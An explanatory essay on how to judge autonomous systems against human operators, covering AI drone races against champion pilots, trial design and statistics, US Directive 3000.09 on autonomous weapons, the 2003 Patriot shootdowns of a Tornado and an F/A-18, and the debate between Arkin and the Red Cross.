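MonoRace completed two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while the best human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. But none of its three opponents recorded a time against it. MonoRace didn't record one in the final either, so it presumably won that race by getting further round the track.

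Two of those opponents finished both of their other heats, so they may have crashed because they took more risks to keep up. Two other AI teams lost their quarter-finals to human pilots without recording a time. The contest is therefore stronger evidence about one team's system than about autonomous drones in general.

Bahnam and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and reliability among the several versions of the control software they trained. The version that won the separate time trial for AI teams completed five of its seven flights, and the most reliable version completed 88 per cent of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. In a race between four AI drones, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it had no way to detect it.

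The human champion, Minchan Kim, won the next contest in January 2026, beating an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five races to four (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The AI team had recorded the fastest lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds (DroneDJ, *Humans vs. AI drones*, 2026). Kim often let the AI drone lead early and flew cleanly behind it. In the deciding race, the AI drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

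### A new track and different light

Kim had already raced an earlier TII drone in two places, which gives a rare measurement of what happens when the surroundings change. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, developed the drone in an arena with motion capture, then moved it to a hangar without any:

| | Drone in the arena | Kim in the arena | Drone in the hangar | Kim in the hangar |
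|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lap (seconds) | 4.65 | 4.71 | 6.02 | 5.80 |
| Laps | 6 | 196 | 45 | 63 |
| Crashes | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The drone was about 1 per cent faster than Kim on average in the arena and nearly 4 per cent slower in the hangar. Its lead in the arena depends on Kim's slowest lap, which took 15.75 seconds. Without that lap, his average would be about 4.65 seconds, the same as the drone's. Kim's best lap in the arena took 3.84 seconds, compared with 4.40 for the drone.

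The AI-piloted drone's lap times in the hangar barely varied, making it much more consistent than Kim. Three of its four crashes there were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim recovered from two of those collisions.

The team also prepared the drone for the hangar. Sunlight through the windows changed during the day, so they photographed the location and retrained the software that finds the gates. At two later venues, one with outdoor light, the team used only 80 new images, adjusted the camera settings and calculated new routes. The drone then beat a professional pilot. The drone can therefore be adapted to new light, but in these cases engineers did part of the work that a human pilot does alone. After the 2026 final, a TII researcher said that lighting not covered in the software's training could still affect the camera.

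New tracks have become less of an obstacle for AI pilots. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that racing software that flew a fixed track at superhuman speed had generally failed on others, and that earlier attempts to fix this made it too slow to compete. Its new method flies unseen tracks without retraining and outperforms the best conventional racing software. This is progress towards a general racing pilot, but beating other software on a new track does not show that the method can beat a person there.

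### Testing the broader claim

Beating a champion does not necessarily mean that a machine could replace an ordinary pilot. MonoRace, for example, finds its position from the rectangular shape of the gates. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt easily to other shapes without training. An amateur who finished ten seconds behind MonoRace in Abu Dhabi could probably fly a course of round hoops that MonoRace could not complete.

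A trial must include ordinary operators to show that a machine matches them across all conditions. In the TII arena, two professional pilots averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds a lap, much slower than Kim's 4.71, and a typical hobbyist would presumably be slower than either. The organisers should test a random sample of qualified people, because a single champion's results don't show how a typical operator performs.

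The organisers should also draw the tasks at random from the whole job, including unfamiliar tracks, poor light, wind, other aircraft and damaged equipment. Neither side should see a task in advance. The software version should stay fixed, because if engineers may retrain it for each task, the trial measures the engineers and the software together. The organisers should decide beforehand how much worse than a human pilot the software can perform and still pass.

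A trial of an AI pilot has to count every failure, including flights the software doesn't finish. For a combat aircraft, the trial should run from take-off to landing, and a takeover by the safety pilot should count as a failure even if the software was winning. DARPA could publish whether the software met the agreed standard without revealing the software's tactics.

If ordinary pilots completed 95 per cent of courses and a machine completed 88 per cent, such a trial would need about 245 flights by each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing 20 conditions separately would take about 4,900 flights by each side, nearly 200 times as many as Swift's 25 races.

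## Autonomous weapons and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An uncrewed fighter that could outfly every human pilot would still need separate permission to choose its own targets. In the United States, the policy on this is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first edition in November 2012, and the current one took effect on 25 January 2023. It classifies weapons by who selects the targets:

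- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person makes the choice.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without any further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

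Suppose an officer sees ten enemy tanks on a drone's video. If she sends a missile against those ten tanks, it is semi-autonomous, even if it picks which one to hit, because she selected that formation. If she sends an identical missile to hit any tank of the same model in a valley, it is autonomous, because under the directive a type of target is not a selected group.

These categories describe only the person's role, so a weapon that can attack only radar transmitters in the open desert counts as just as autonomous as one that could fight anywhere. The directive therefore has no equivalent of SAE's Level 5.

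The category also depends on intended use, much as an SAE level does. Just Security, an online journal, points out that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are used as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy. A unit that loses its radio link under fire may be tempted to switch such a weapon to its autonomous mode. Commanders must prevent this unless the weapon has specific approval or an exemption, so enforcement depends on their discipline.

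Software that directs other weapons is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a program that chooses targets and assigns drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. A drone that attacks a target chosen by such a program fits neither main category neatly, because neither the drone nor a person selected the target.

### Appropriate human judgment

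The directive mainly requires that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop, so nobody has to approve each shot. The judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send the weapon, how long it may search and what it may attack. A Pentagon official told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

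Requiring human judgment over a weapon's use is different from requiring the weapon to match a human operator. A weapon that mistakes tractors for tanks twice as often as a trained soldier could still meet the human judgment requirement if its commander knows about the weakness and uses it only where there are no farms. If nobody can confine a weapon to an area or call it off, it could fail the requirement even if it is more accurate than any soldier.

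This is a sensible way to treat a tool with known limits, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate", so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it was in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

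The wording may still change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new edition by early December.

Congress may also write the human-judgment requirement into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act would do this (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require ways to intervene in or end an attack, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

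### Tests and approvals

Under Directive 3000.09, testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to a self-driving car's fallback, though the commander may set different limits for each mission.

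Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Whenever engineers change the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without a radio link, the Pentagon's chief operational tester can order extra tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require new tests of the whole system. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing.

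Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must now tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

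The main exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against fast or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment, not people.

The directive requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The mission requirement rules out a weapon that avoids unintended attacks by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and doesn't base one on human performance.

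### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew watches the results on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft mistaken for Iraqi missiles.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The aircraft had just started to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer an electronic challenge,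 so the crew fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The software identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met the criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

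The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have prevented the mistake. It was supposed to answer an encrypted challenge, called Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, called Mode 1. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. But there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

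The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which it could not have done after a complete loss of power.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

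The engagement was arguably semi-autonomous under today's directive, because a person decided to fire. But the crew knew little about the target beyond what the system displayed, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A human decision gives little protection when the person cannot independently check the machine's classification.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, came to a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries had so many chances to observe them that even a very rare error was likely to occur.

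If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms over the whole war. The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, so almost a third of the 13 alarms would be false, even though the software classified 99.99 per cent of sorties correctly.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. According to *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026), the battery reported the track to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The command centre ordered two Patriot launches, which destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

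The matching reports made the operators more and more confident. But two batteries that use the same criteria can misread the same flight path, much as two copies of a neural network can misread the same runway lights. The second report may therefore have added almost no new evidence.

Better communications alone would therefore not have prevented both shootdowns. The Tornado's crew died partly because a battery was cut off from its headquarters, but near Karbala the links between the batteries and the command centre helped the error spread.

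### What the tests had missed

Some of the problems were known before the war, so better testing would not have helped with them. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

The IFF checks and the Patriot crew's training also had gaps. The British checked the Tornado's IFF on the ground, so they could miss a fault that appeared in flight. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Patriot crew had practised recognising generic threats, but its training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

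A trial that counts only the missiles a Patriot stops cannot show how it treats friendly aircraft. To find the Tornado error, testers would have had to send an aircraft with silent IFF down a landing route towards a battery that lacked codes and a good link to its headquarters. None of these conditions is unusual, but testers who examined them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

Directive 3000.09 would now require realistic tests and training in the system's limitations. However, a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt from senior review, because it defends against fast attacks and fires at equipment. The exemption assumes that the weapon can tell equipment from people, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile.

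### Whether an unaided crew would have done better

A slower crew would probably not have shot down the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew that had to work out the target's speed, height and heading from raw radar signals might not have finished by then.

The same slowness could have been disastrous against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. People working without the software probably could not have matched that.

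People who can see the target also make such mistakes. Newdick describes how, in 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. The crew of a surveillance aircraft knew that the Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots.

An unaided crew would therefore probably have handled the Tornado better but done worse at the battery's main job. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. For example, a battery could fire automatically at tracks that only a ballistic missile could produce, and give its crew more time to assess tracks that might be landing aircraft. But a real anti-radiation missile would sometimes destroy the radar while the crew was still deciding.

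### Why weapons are harder to verify than cars

An enemy who learns how a weapon recognises tanks can change what its tanks look like, whereas fog doesn't become harder to drive through because a company has tested its cars in it. Suppose a weapon identifies 99 tanks out of 100 in trials, but a month into a war the enemy has covered its tanks with heat shields and left heated wrecks in nearby villages. The commander can no longer use the trial result to predict how often the weapon will be right.

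The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly and that testers confirm they can. Quick reprogramming conflicts with the demand for retesting, because every change weakens the evidence from earlier versions. An army losing soldiers to a new decoy may not wait a month for tests, as a carmaker can before releasing an update.

Combat also provides very little data. Two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but with only two events the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. This range is of limited use because many of those sorties never came near a Patriot battery. Peacetime trials can supply more data, but only about the countermeasures the testers thought of.

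The loss of a friendly aircraft is also the easiest kind of error to discover. The air force knows that an aircraft is missing, and in the Tornado's case investigators had the wreckage and a data recorder. If a weapon hits a civilian lorry far behind enemy lines, perhaps nobody will examine the lorry, and the attackers may record a successful strike. The Senate committee's draft would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would be an improvement, but the register could include only errors that someone noticed.

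There is also no agreed human error rate for telling combatants from civilians. Suppose that 1,000 cars approach a checkpoint and two carry bombs. The soldiers fire at five cars, one of which has a bomb. They fire at only 0.4 per cent of the harmless cars (four of 998), but 80 per cent of the cars they fire at are harmless, and they miss half of the bombs. All three figures measure the soldiers' errors, and a machine could do better than the soldiers on one and worse on another.

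Calculating any of these rates requires a count of the times soldiers held their fire, which armies rarely have. The correct answer can also be uncertain. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier trying to surrender, and people who review the video may disagree about which he was.

### Test guidance in the United States, Britain and NATO

Military guidance on AI gives more detail on how to test systems than on what results are good enough. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, require each system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. A 2024 Pentagon manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09 lists minimum thresholds for risk and reliability among the priorities for research.

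NATO's 2021 principles are nearly the same as the American ones on reliability. They also call for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, sets rules for making military AI dependable from planning onwards. Since 2022, British policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. That wording is about as flexible as the American phrase.

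The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found in an October report that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

In December 2025 the GAO had also recommended changes to weapon testing in general, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development, partly on digital models of the weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would make that office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies.

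### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His standard allows a machine to be imperfect as long as it commits fewer violations than people in the same situation.

Arkin gives several reasons. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is surer of the target. It feels no anger or fear and doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. It might also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could follow. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

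Soldiers' own conduct makes the argument hard to dismiss. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A machine that reliably did neither would be an improvement.

The Tornado case supports part of his argument. The crew fired because it believed its battery was under attack, and a machine the army was willing to lose could have waited. But armies value their radars as well as their crews, and a battery that doesn't defend itself can't protect the troops behind it.

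An ethical governor would probably not have prevented the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". Firing at an incoming missile is lawful, so a governor that received the label "anti-radiation missile" would have allowed the launch. Arkin's case is much stronger for crimes committed in anger than for honest mistakes in identifying the target.

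### Who has to decide

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that the law places duties on people, so more accurate machines would not fully answer its objections. A commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must answer for that judgment. A machine that made the same choices as a good commander would not take on the commander's duty by doing so.

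The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to replacing a human decision to kill with a machine's calculation. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use them.

A supporter of Arkin can reply that the civilians at risk would rather live. If a machine would kill 10 civilians where soldiers would kill 20, insisting on soldiers would mean 10 more deaths. This is a powerful argument if the figures are reliable, but nobody can currently supply them because error is hard to measure in war. Even with good figures, the two sides would still disagree about whether fewer deaths justify taking the decision away from humans.

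A commander who sends out a well-understood weapon for an hour over a known area has still made a judgment and can answer for it, so the legal objection is much weaker in that case than against a weapon that searches for weeks across a region where civilians come and go. Directive 3000.09 could permit either weapon if senior officials found the level of human judgment appropriate.

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss where to set limits on autonomous weapons. The meetings fall under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017. It works by consensus, so one country can block a text that nearly all the others support. Many governments want a binding treaty, but Russia has resisted one, and the United States has preferred nonbinding commitments.
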